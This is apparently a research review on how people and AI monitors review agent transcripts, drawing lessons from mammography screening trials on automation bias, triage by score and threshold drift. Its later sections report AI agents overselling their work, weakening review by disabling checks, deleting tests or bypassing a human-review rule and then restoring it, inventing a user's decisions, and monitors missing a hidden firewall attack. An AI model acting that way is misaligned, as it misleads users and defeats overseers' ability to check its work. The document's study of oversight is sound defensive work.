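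One of the researchers reviewed 90 of 180 transcripts from a pilot with the automatic labels in view. For 67 of the 90, this reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question. Later, two annotators judged 40 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing any labels. The table shows how often each person agreed with the automatic labels, out of the labels that could be compared.

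| Label | Reviewer who saw the labels | First blinded annotator | Second blinded annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agent recovered from the wrong result | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrong result mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Agent checked the calculation | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

The perfect score for final answers comes entirely from the one-step confirmations. The labels were reliable, since the blinded annotators also agreed with all of them. But the reviewer's 67 confirmations could not have established that, because a one-step confirmation leaves the same record whether the reviewer checked every label or glanced at the screen and clicked.

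A simple formula shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a reviewer accepts a share *a* of the labels without checking them, and would agree with a share *g* of the labels after an independent judgement. If the unchecked labels are no better or worse than the rest,

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*

The share of transcripts confirmed in one step, *a*, is 74%. In the worst case, where the reviewer checked none of these, a program whose labels deserve 70% agreement would appear to have 92%. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure favours agreement.

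The perfect scores for recovery have another weakness. The first round of review exposed gaps in the program that tracked wrong results, so the researchers improved it and then measured agreement on the same transcripts. Before the change, the reviewer agreed with only 14 of the 18 labels on whether a wrong result had mattered.

The label for checking did worst because the program counted any repeated calculation as a check. Agents stuck in a loop repeat calculations without checking anything, and this flaw caused 12 of the reviewer's 14 disagreements. The reviewer noticed the flaw despite seeing the labels. We cannot attribute the blinded annotators' lower agreement to blinding alone, because they judged different transcripts, chosen at random. They also agreed with each other on only 30 of 40, so the question was hard to answer.

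### Recording a verdict before seeing the monitor's

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the machine's. American regulators require this order for CAD, and Kunar tested it with 20 people who had no medical training. Each judged 1,000 mammograms with the software's marks visible from the start, and 1,000 with the marks hidden until they had given a first answer, which they could then change. One in ten images contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and left 20% unmarked.

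People missed 21% of cancers when they answered before seeing the machine's marks and 29% when they saw the marks immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms. Kunar recommends answering first as the default for clinics.

The detailed results give less support to the idea that this order protects people from wrong verdicts. Answering first did not significantly reduce misses when the software had left a cancer unmarked, or false alarms when it had marked healthy tissue. The improvement came from cancers where the software had marked the wrong place. People only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where, so anyone who believed the wrong mark still got credit for finding the cancer. Kunar acknowledges this ambiguity.

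However, when the mark was correct, people missed more cancers if they answered first (11%) than if they saw the marks from the start (6%). Kunar suggests that some people stuck to their first answer. They also spent only about half a second on the second look, after 1.3 seconds on the first. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, people searched less of the image on the first look when they expected help from software, which may be another drawback of answering first.

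In a separate experiment, people who could choose whether to see the marks asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but they raised fewer false alarms.

Readers in the Swedish MASAI trial, a large trial of breast screening, also used the two-step order, looking at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). But the trial also used AI to choose how many people read each case (see "Letting a machine decide which cases get two readers"), so we can't tell from its results what effect the order had.

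For transcripts, the best argument for answering first is that it records the reviewer's unaided verdict. A team can then check how often reviewers change their verdicts after seeing the monitor's, and whether the changes are for the better. A reviewer who still disagrees with a flag could pass the transcript to a colleague instead of closing it, to limit the drawback that Kunar found. Kunar suggests something similar, sending such cases to a third party or arbitration.

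Reviewers who receive only transcripts that the monitor has flagged know its verdict before they start, which makes it harder to have them judge first and see the verdict afterward. The team would have to mix in transcripts that the monitor passed, without saying which is which. The extra reading takes time, but it gives the team a chance to find failures that the monitor missed.

### Showing evidence without a score

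A monitor could also list passages for a reviewer to check without rating how suspicious they are or indicating whether they amount to a failure. The reviewer would spend less time searching but would still have to make the judgement.

None of these studies compared the same evidence with and without a score. Kunar's experiments come closest. Their marks were plain red boxes with no score, and people still relied on them too much. A list of passages is also a kind of verdict, since it implies that the rest of the transcript is less important. The risk is greatest when the evidence of a failure is in a passage the monitor didn't cite.

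Conti and colleagues favour AI that explains its reasoning, so that radiologists can judge whether to trust it. In transcript review, an explanation might help a reviewer spot a weak argument, but a fluent one could make a wrong verdict more convincing. If Anthropic's monitors had explained their verdict by repeating the model's claim about a simulation, a reviewer might have believed it too.

Describing the software honestly seems more promising. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on the software when told it was more fallible. A review team could tell reviewers how often the monitor has been wrong on each kind of failure, if the team has measured this on transcripts that people judged without seeing the monitor's output.

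A team could test the effect of scores directly by showing half the reviewers the cited passages with a score and the other half the passages alone. It would need transcripts for which it knows the correct verdict, including some that the monitor got wrong. It should count the wrong verdicts that reviewers accepted separately from the correct ones they dismissed, because a single accuracy figure might not show that one fell while the other rose.

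### Requiring a reason for each dismissal

The third remedy would require the reviewer to write down why a flag is wrong before dismissing it. None of these studies tested this. The argument for it is that a team could check the written reasons.

A useful reason addresses the monitor's specific concern and points to evidence. A colleague can verify "The agent had permission to delete this folder, according to the instructions on page 2", but not "looks fine". Among the 93 overruled cancers in the 2026 arbitration study, the AI had marked the cancer itself in some cases and the wrong place in others. Reviewers' reasons would also help the team tell these two situations apart. If reviewers often write that the cited passage was harmless, the team should check whether they went on to read the rest of the transcript.

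The time reviewers spend explaining dismissals depends mostly on how many false alarms the monitor raises. If it wrongly flags 3% of 10,000 transcripts, reviewers would have about 300 dismissals to explain, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. Reviewers under time pressure may start to paste in stock phrases, so someone needs to read a sample of the reasons.

Requiring a reason only for dismissals also makes it easier to accept a flag than to reject one, which could encourage the automation bias that the other remedies are meant to reduce. Reviewers should therefore also give a reason when they uphold a flag, citing evidence from the transcript rather than the monitor's explanation.

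## Letting a machine decide which cases get two readers

Software can also determine how many people read a case. A screening programme might assign two readers to mammograms that an AI scores as suspicious and one to the rest, which would cut the reading by nearly half. Transcript teams often go further and use a monitor's score to decide whether anyone reads a transcript at all.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

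Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Software called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

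The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were told to switch these marks on at the end of each reading. They were also told to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they did not simply obey the software.

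Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines the two reports.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
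| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. If a share *h* of examinations gets a second reader,

share of readings saved = (1 − *h*) / 2

Only 7.2% of the examinations scored 10, so the formula gives a saving of 46%. The actual saving was slightly smaller, apparently because both totals include readings at consensus meetings. This kind of rule can't save more than half the readings, because every examination still gets one reader.

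AI-supported screening led to few extra recalls for each extra cancer it found. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers and 83 more recalls, or about one extra recall per extra cancer, compared with 7.5 for the second reader in the Dutch series. Some of the additional cancers were dangerous, as screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade 1, so overdiagnosis may explain some of them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

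### The 12% difference in interval cancers

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a reduction caused by AI, but the trial can't support that claim.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its goal.

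The same interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the data are compatible with no difference. The observed gap is 11 cancers, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two groups with about 90 cancers each. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, describes the 12% reduction as non-significant. A trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 12%.

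The result is still valuable because radiologists did 44% less reading, and the trial makes it unlikely that interval cancers rose by more than about a fifth. A review team that wants to cut its reading could likewise set a margin by deciding beforehand how many more missed failures it would accept in exchange for the hours saved.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. With interval cancers counted as misses, screening detected 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Randomly assigned groups of equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

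Most of the missing cancers in the control group may have been present but not yet causing symptoms. If all 65 were, the true sensitivity of double reading was at most 62%, and the improvement from AI was larger than reported. Alternatively, some of the extra cancers in the AI group would never have caused harm. The next screening round should help distinguish these explanations, because cancers that double reading missed should start to appear in the control group.

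### Sorting, visible scores and marks

MASAI cannot show which part of the AI support found the extra cancers, because screening for every woman in the AI group included the sorting, the visible score, the marks where the score was high enough, and the instruction to recall women with the highest scores.

Sorting by itself probably did not help, since it removed the second reader from nearly 93% of examinations. The marks are a more likely cause, although readers can rely on them too much (see "Readers who are shown the machine's verdict"). The visible score may also have mattered. Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the low-prevalence effect, showing the score to create a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists stricter when cancer was unlikely and quicker to flag when it was likely.

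The two-step reading was therefore less independent than it sounds. Radiologists looked at the image before they saw any marks, but they already knew whether the software had classified the woman as high-risk. They also knew which group they were reading, because they rolled a die before each session to choose it.

The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, tells Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is scoring the control group's examinations with the same software. They want to see whether AI reduced false alarms in examinations with low scores and missed cancers in those with high scores. They are also checking which interval cancers were visible on the earlier images. The scoring analysis could show where radiologists' decisions changed, but a trial would need separate groups with and without marks to show whether the marks or the scores caused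 the change.

A review team that adopted only the sorting should therefore expect to do fewer readings and find slightly fewer failures, not 29% more.

### PRAIM: readers who chose their software

A larger German study, PRAIM, kept two readers for every woman and used AI to guide their attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women whose mammograms 119 radiologists read at 12 sites. The software, made by the German company Vara, had two functions:

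- **Normal triage** tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It tagged 57% of them.
- **The safety net** covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist passed one of these as normal, an alert appeared, showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

For each examination, a radiologist could use the AI viewer or the usual software, and nobody assigned women to a group. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through the AI viewer. In 59% of the AI group, only one reader did.

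Some radiologists chose their software based on the AI's tags. They read the cases tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to the usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus meetings were easier if everyone had marked the images in the same program. As a result, suspicious cases tended to end up in the control group, which made AI look worse at finding cancer than it was.

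The researchers had to change their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated the chance that it would end up in the AI group, given the pair of readers and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The correction had a large effect:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
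| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Recalls are higher with AI before the adjustment and about equal after it. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and ran a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. These are good checks, but the placebo result was compatible with a bias of about 10% in either direction. The adjustment also treats all cases without a "normal" tag alike. If a radiologist glanced at an untagged case, thought it looked bad and changed viewers, the method would not correct for that. PRAIM is good evidence that AI support can work in ordinary clinics, but its 18% figure is less certain than a randomised result of the same size.

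In the AI group, the safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because the other reader may have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts.

The "normal" tag was right about nearly all the women who received it. Readers found cancer in only 20 of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 17% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have fallen by 15%.

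That calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found at the time. They may have missed some in tagged examinations, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. In the control group, readers found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The cancer counts are small, the groups were not randomised, and readers in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women, so this is only weak evidence that the tag led them to miss cancers. Interval cancers would be a better test, but the study has not yet reported them.

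### Google's system in English screening

AI can also take the place of the second reader. People then reread a case only if the reader and the AI disagree or, at centres that arbitrate every flag, if either one flags it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested this with Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at the five UK services.

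| | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.541 | 0.437 |
| Specificity | 0.943 | 0.952 |

Both sensitivities look low because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers from the next screening round, which made up 39% of the total. The AI's sensitivity was 0.913 for the cancers that screening had found. The AI flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more without it. It also flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers, but located the cancer in only 58% of those it flagged, or about one in seven of all interval cancers.

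The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, while arbitration readings rose by 60%. Overall reading time fell by 32%. Detection rose by about 18% at services that arbitrate every recall and 20% at those that arbitrate only disagreements.

The study's totals imply that one arbitration reading counted as five ordinary readings. At that rate, the arrangement still saves work despite the extra arbitration. The saving would disappear if settling a disagreement took 25 times as long as an ordinary reading. A transcript team would need to compare these times for its own work before copying the arrangement, since a suspected deception may take far longer to investigate than a transcript takes to skim.

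The gain in detection is less certain than the saving in time, because old records can't show how arbiters would have treated AI flags that nobody saw at the time. In the arbitration study described earlier, people overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer.

### A threshold that stopped fitting

The researchers also ran the AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London, without showing its results to anyone treating the women. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016, and the live test began in late 2023.

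| Women flagged | First service: AI | First service: first reader | Second service: AI | Second service: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| After the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, they raised the threshold, aiming for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. The first service then met this target, but the second did not.

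The AI ranked cases about as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve for screening-detected cancers of 0.98 on both old and new images. But the scores had shifted, so the old threshold fell at a different point on the curve. One cause was new equipment. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Readers had also become stricter, and the mix of women had changed.

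MASAI's software had a milder form of the same problem. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of the Swedish examinations scored 10. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran the same version of the software on 99,489 Norwegian examinations, and 10.5% scored 10.

A new agent could affect a monitor the way a new X-ray machine affects screening software. If it writes longer messages, uses different tools or explains itself in a different style, the monitor's scores could shift even if the agent fails no more or less often than the old one. A team could respond by reviewing the top 10% of transcripts by score instead of every transcript above a fixed threshold. That keeps the workload steady, but it would hide a real increase in the failure rate. The team should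 also record how many transcripts exceed the old threshold, and read some of them before deciding whether the new agent fails more often or the monitor's scale has shifted.

The London researchers adjusted the threshold using the share of women flagged, because outcomes were not yet known. That share can show that a system flags too many women, but not what it misses. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) say that the best way to use AI in screening is still unknown, and that programmes must monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found. Those figures are available quickly, but a programme also needs to count interval cancers to learn whether it can safely rely on low scores.

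### Where the cancers are among the scores

Allocating readers by score works only if the score gathers most true cases into a small group. Otherwise the second readers are looking in the wrong place. The Norwegian data show how well MASAI's software does this:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3%) | 64 (33%) |
| 8–9 | 18.7% | 50 (7%) | 44 (23%) |
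| 10 | 10.5% | 617 (90%) | 87 (45%) |

If *k* is the share of detectable cancers with a score of 10, and *r* is the share that only a second reader would find, then sorting without any other AI support loses

share of cancers lost = (1 − *k*) × *r*

With *k* at 90% and *r* at 12%, as in the Dutch series, the loss is about 1.2% of the cancers that double reading would find. Giving a random tenth of examinations a second reader would lose almost 11%. The real loss from sorting may be higher than 1.2%, because cancers with low scores may also be hard for people to see.

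The score is much better at flagging cancers that radiologists found than cancers they missed. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since many interval cancers were not visible at screening. Still, a programme would overestimate its software if it checked the scores only against cancers its readers had caught.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with Vara's software in about a million Norwegian examinations (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*). The lowest-scoring 70% of examinations contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening and 34.5% of the interval cancers. If nobody had read those examinations, sensitivity would have fallen only from 76.7% to 75.3%. But they included 107 cancers found at screening, and both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion for 12 of these.

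Sorting also changes what each reader expects. In the Norwegian data, about one in 17 examinations with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 1,250 of the others. A person who read 5,000 low-scoring examinations in a year would see about four such cancers. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be strongest in the examinations that only one person reads, where no colleague can catch a miss.

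### What transcript monitors lack

MASAI's rule left room for machine error because every woman's mammogram had at least one human reader. A monitor usually determines whether a transcript gets one human reader or none, as OpenAI's does for its internal coding agents.

In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts with 10 failures, suppose two reviewers both read the 10% of transcripts with the highest scores. Each reviewer has 70% sensitivity, their errors are independent, and the team escalates any transcript that either one flags.

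| Failures in the top tenth | Found if one reviewer reads the rest | Found if nobody reads the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| 4.5 of 10 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 of 10 (no better than chance) | 7.2 | 0.9 |

The first row is close to the Norwegian software's result for all cancers, and the second is close to its result for interval cancers. If every transcript has at least one reviewer, even a useless monitor does little damage. Leaving the low-scoring transcripts unread cuts the number of readings from 11,000 to 2,000, but the team then depends almost entirely on the monitor.

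The transcripts that monitors flag probably do contain a disproportionate share of some kinds of failure. Anthropic's widened search flagged 1.9% of transcripts, and these contained all four known breaches of real systems, although its original search and its new monitors had each missed one. Monitors should find obvious actions, such as connecting to an outside server, more easily than deception that depends on what the agent knew. "How far people and models agree on agent transcripts" examines how accurate monitors are on long logs.

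A programme must also learn later about the misses in its low-score group, or it cannot tell whether the score has stopped working. Breast screening does this by recording interval cancers, which is how MASAI could count 82 women whose cancers AI-supported screening had not found.

Transcript monitors do not meet it. Some missed failures come to light later, for example when a customer complains about a wrong charge or an engineer finds a deleted database. But an invented citation that nobody checks, or a test that an agent passed by cheating, may never cause a visible problem. The failures that surface are also likely to be the conspicuous ones, so judging the monitor by them would make it look better than it is.

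A team has to create this follow-up itself by having people read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts without seeing the scores. A small sample is weak evidence. In the example, 9,000 transcripts fall below the threshold. If reviewers read 300 of them, find no failures and miss none, the other 8,700 could still contain nearly 90 failures. Seeded failures would help check both the monitor and the reviewers, but only for the kinds of failure the team thought to include.

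## How far people and models agree on agent transcripts

Rereading a sample of the transcripts a monitor passed reveals its misses only if the readers can recognise a failure. Several studies from 2026 had people judge agents' work. Most report how often those people agreed with one another or with an AI judge, which is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

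### Customer-service agents

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary transcript review. Im ran agents 2,160 times on a benchmark in which they serve simulated airline and retail customers. The agents could change a database of bookings and orders, and a written policy set out which changes were allowed. In some tasks, the right response was to refuse the customer's request.

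Im and a colleague from the same company each independently judged 120 of the runs. They could see the policy, the full transcript and every database change, but not the verdicts of any automatic evaluator, the model's name or the benchmark's own answer. The table shows how often they agreed on each of three questions.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
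| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (first round) | 65% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Did it comply with the policy? (second round) | 74% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75% | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Policy compliance was the hardest question. After the first round, the two annotators met and decided that an agent complies if the final state follows the policy, even if the agent made a mistake along the way and corrected it. They then judged all 120 runs again. Agreement rose, but kappa did not, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often and so were more likely to agree by chance.

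The new rule suits a company that mainly cares whether its bookings are right. It would be a poor rule for finding alignment failures, because an agent that takes an unauthorised action and then reverses it has still taken it.

Even after the second round, the annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs. They settled these cases together, with no third reviewer. Im chose the sample to cover different patterns of disagreement among the automatic evaluators, so the sampled runs may be harder to judge than average. The transcripts were short, though, with a median of about 11,800 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which takes about eight minutes to read.

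AI judges did worse. GPT-4.1 mini judged every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. Checking only the judge's consistency would not have revealed this disagreement.

In 11 of the 120 runs, the annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. Im gave three models the full transcripts, with and without the policy:

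| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 73% of the runs in which the agent had done everything right, up from 20% without the policy. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing the database, and Sol caught 34 of these without the policy and 51 with it. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 in both cases, so the policy made Sol more likely to flag a run but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. Someone who looked only at the forbidden changes would wrongly conclude that the policy had fixed the judge.

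Im recommends adding a simple rule that uses no AI model. It flags a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was nearly guaranteed because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. It caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions, which is a fairer test. In most of the others, the agent made a change that the task called for but got the details or timing wrong. The rule also requires someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change, which is practical for flight cancellations but much harder for open-ended research.

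### Agent-written analyses

Experts can disagree even more on questions of degree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs but did not ask for a particular result. The agents' conclusions tended to match the beliefs they were given.

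Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They did not know which belief the agent had received or that an AI had written the analysis. They decided whether each analysis contained a methodological error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. Gwet's coefficient averaged 0.30 between pairs of reviewers. Reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, so a coefficient of 0.30 means that two reviewers agreed on only about 60% of them.

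An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, matched the majority of the three people on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), with a coefficient of 0.52. A majority of three is a steadier standard than one person's opinion, so this result isn't directly comparable with the agreement between people, which looks lower. The majority passed 31 of the 40 analyses, so a reviewer who passed every one would have matched it 78% of the time.

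When one answer is much more common than the other, a program's agreement with a reviewer is worth comparing with the agreement it would reach by always giving the common answer. In the calculator audit by Adeniji and colleagues, the program agreed with the reviewer on whether the agent had checked its work in 67 of 81 transcripts. A program that always answered "no" would have agreed in 75.

Miao and colleagues' reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis, not the agent's log. Each agent had tried 100 statistical models and picked one to report, and its choice tended to favour its assigned belief. Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions about immigration even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. The reviewers may have been right that most of the analyses were defensible, but they could not have known how each agent had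 chosen its model. A log would show the other 99 models, which is a good reason to give reviewers the transcript as well as the report. The study did not test whether reviewers would then notice the selection.

### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

The closest match to radiology practice is a study of code and specifications, not transcripts. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agent programs in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They used AI to find each place where a program hands a decision to a language model, and to work out which checks the program should apply and which it does. Two of the researchers judged the AI's work without seeing each other's labels, and a third settled every disagreement after reading both sets of reasons. Before the main review, the team refined its guidelines on six of the programs and then froze the guidelines.

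The two reviewers disagreed on 604 of 17,428 judgments (3.5%), almost the same share as in the English trial of reading order. Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across tasks.

The coefficients are high partly because most of the AI's work was correct and both reviewers passed it. One task was to check that a specification described what the code should achieve without copying how it worked. Gwet's coefficient for this task was 0.92, but kappa was only 0.33. If the two reviewers flagged specifications about equally often, these figures imply that fewer than a quarter of the specifications flagged by at least one reviewer were flagged by both.

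The format of the task probably helped too. Each judgment covered one narrow claim, and the AI had to cite the lines of code that supported it. A team reviewing transcripts could copy this by replacing "Did the agent deceive its user?" with narrower questions, such as whether the agent ran the tests that it reported as passing. But reviewers could more easily overlook a failure that none of the narrower questions covers.

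Weng and colleagues' reviewers did not see each other's judgments, but they did see the AI's answers, since their job was to check them. Reviewers worked the same way in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them, then two people independently read each complete transcript and decided on the final labels. The draft saves a great deal of work, but both people start from it, so both could miss anything it leaves out.

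*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the AI judge's output from its human reviewers. The reviewers judged about 224 transcripts of agents doing industrial tasks and spent 8 to 12 minutes on each. The hardest cases were when an agent used the wrong tool but reached the right answer by luck. But only one person judged each transcript, so the study can compare people with the AI but not with one another.

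### Overselling and weakened review in real coding sessions

The studies so far used benchmarks or tasks that researchers had set. In 2026, researchers also looked for failures in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from their own organisation and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for two kinds of failure:

- **Overselling** means that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or better tested than the evidence in the transcript supports.
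- **Weakened review**, which the researchers call monitor evasion, means that the agent reduces the scrutiny of its own work without the user's permission. It might switch off an automatic check, skip a required review or delete a failing test.

To detect overselling, the judge listed the agent's claims, searched the transcript for evidence for each one, and assessed whether a user would be misled. It also marked close calls. It rated each session by its worst point, so a later correction did not cancel a false claim. Im's annotators used the opposite rule for policy compliance, so the same transcript could get opposite labels under the two rules.

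A failure counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent asked its user 16 questions through a broken tool that returned only blank answers. It then invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In another, an agent removed the rule that required human review, merged its code into the main version of the project, and then put the rule back.

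The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe weakened review in 1.9%. Both rates are far higher than the one failure per 1,000 transcripts in the earlier example. At 1.9%, 10,000 transcripts would contain 190 failures, and about 31% of the transcripts the reviewer flagged would be real failures, rather than the 2.3% in that example.

The rates may not apply to other users. One person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that person had given agents explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to weaken.

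To check the judge, the researchers ran it on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read a selection of those it rated severe, and rewrote its instructions where it had made mistakes. They also compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

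Most of this effort went into removing false alarms among the severe cases. It provides much less evidence about severe failures the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher. The researchers also say lies by omission were hard to spot, because finding them meant checking the entire transcript for something the agent had failed to do or mention.

### Dangerous actions in very long transcripts

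AI monitors miss more dangerous actions in longer transcripts. Researchers put 800,000 tokens of harmless coding activity in front of transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

These ratios don't give the miss rates themselves. A monitor whose misses double from 1% to 2% is still very good, while one that goes from 3% to 90% is nearly useless. All three companies have since released newer models, which may miss less in long transcripts. But a monitor tested only on short transcripts will probably miss more in long ones.

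The researchers suggest adding periodic reminders to the transcript for the monitor to look for dangerous actions. A reminder after every tool call helped monitors notice obvious attacks. It did not help with the subtler firewall attacks when 300,000 tokens of harmless activity came before them and another 300,000 after.

A person would need about 40 hours to read 800,000 tokens. None of these studies tested whether people also miss more as transcripts get longer.

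### The missing test of human reviewers

No published study appears to have measured how often trained people miss known failures in long transcripts. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the safety organisation Apollo Research, planted failures in real transcripts to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss. They report that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review those monitors' flags. They also say that Anthropic did not evaluate its human review step extensively and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

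The closest study to such a test used short, invented examples. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 mini wrote pairs of action sequences for the same task, one ethical and one with a hidden unethical aim, such as reserving PhD places for particular applicants. People with relevant degrees or backgrounds saw only the steps before the first openly unethical one and judged whether the sequence was leading to an unethical action. At least two people judged each of 200 sequences, and their average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.907.

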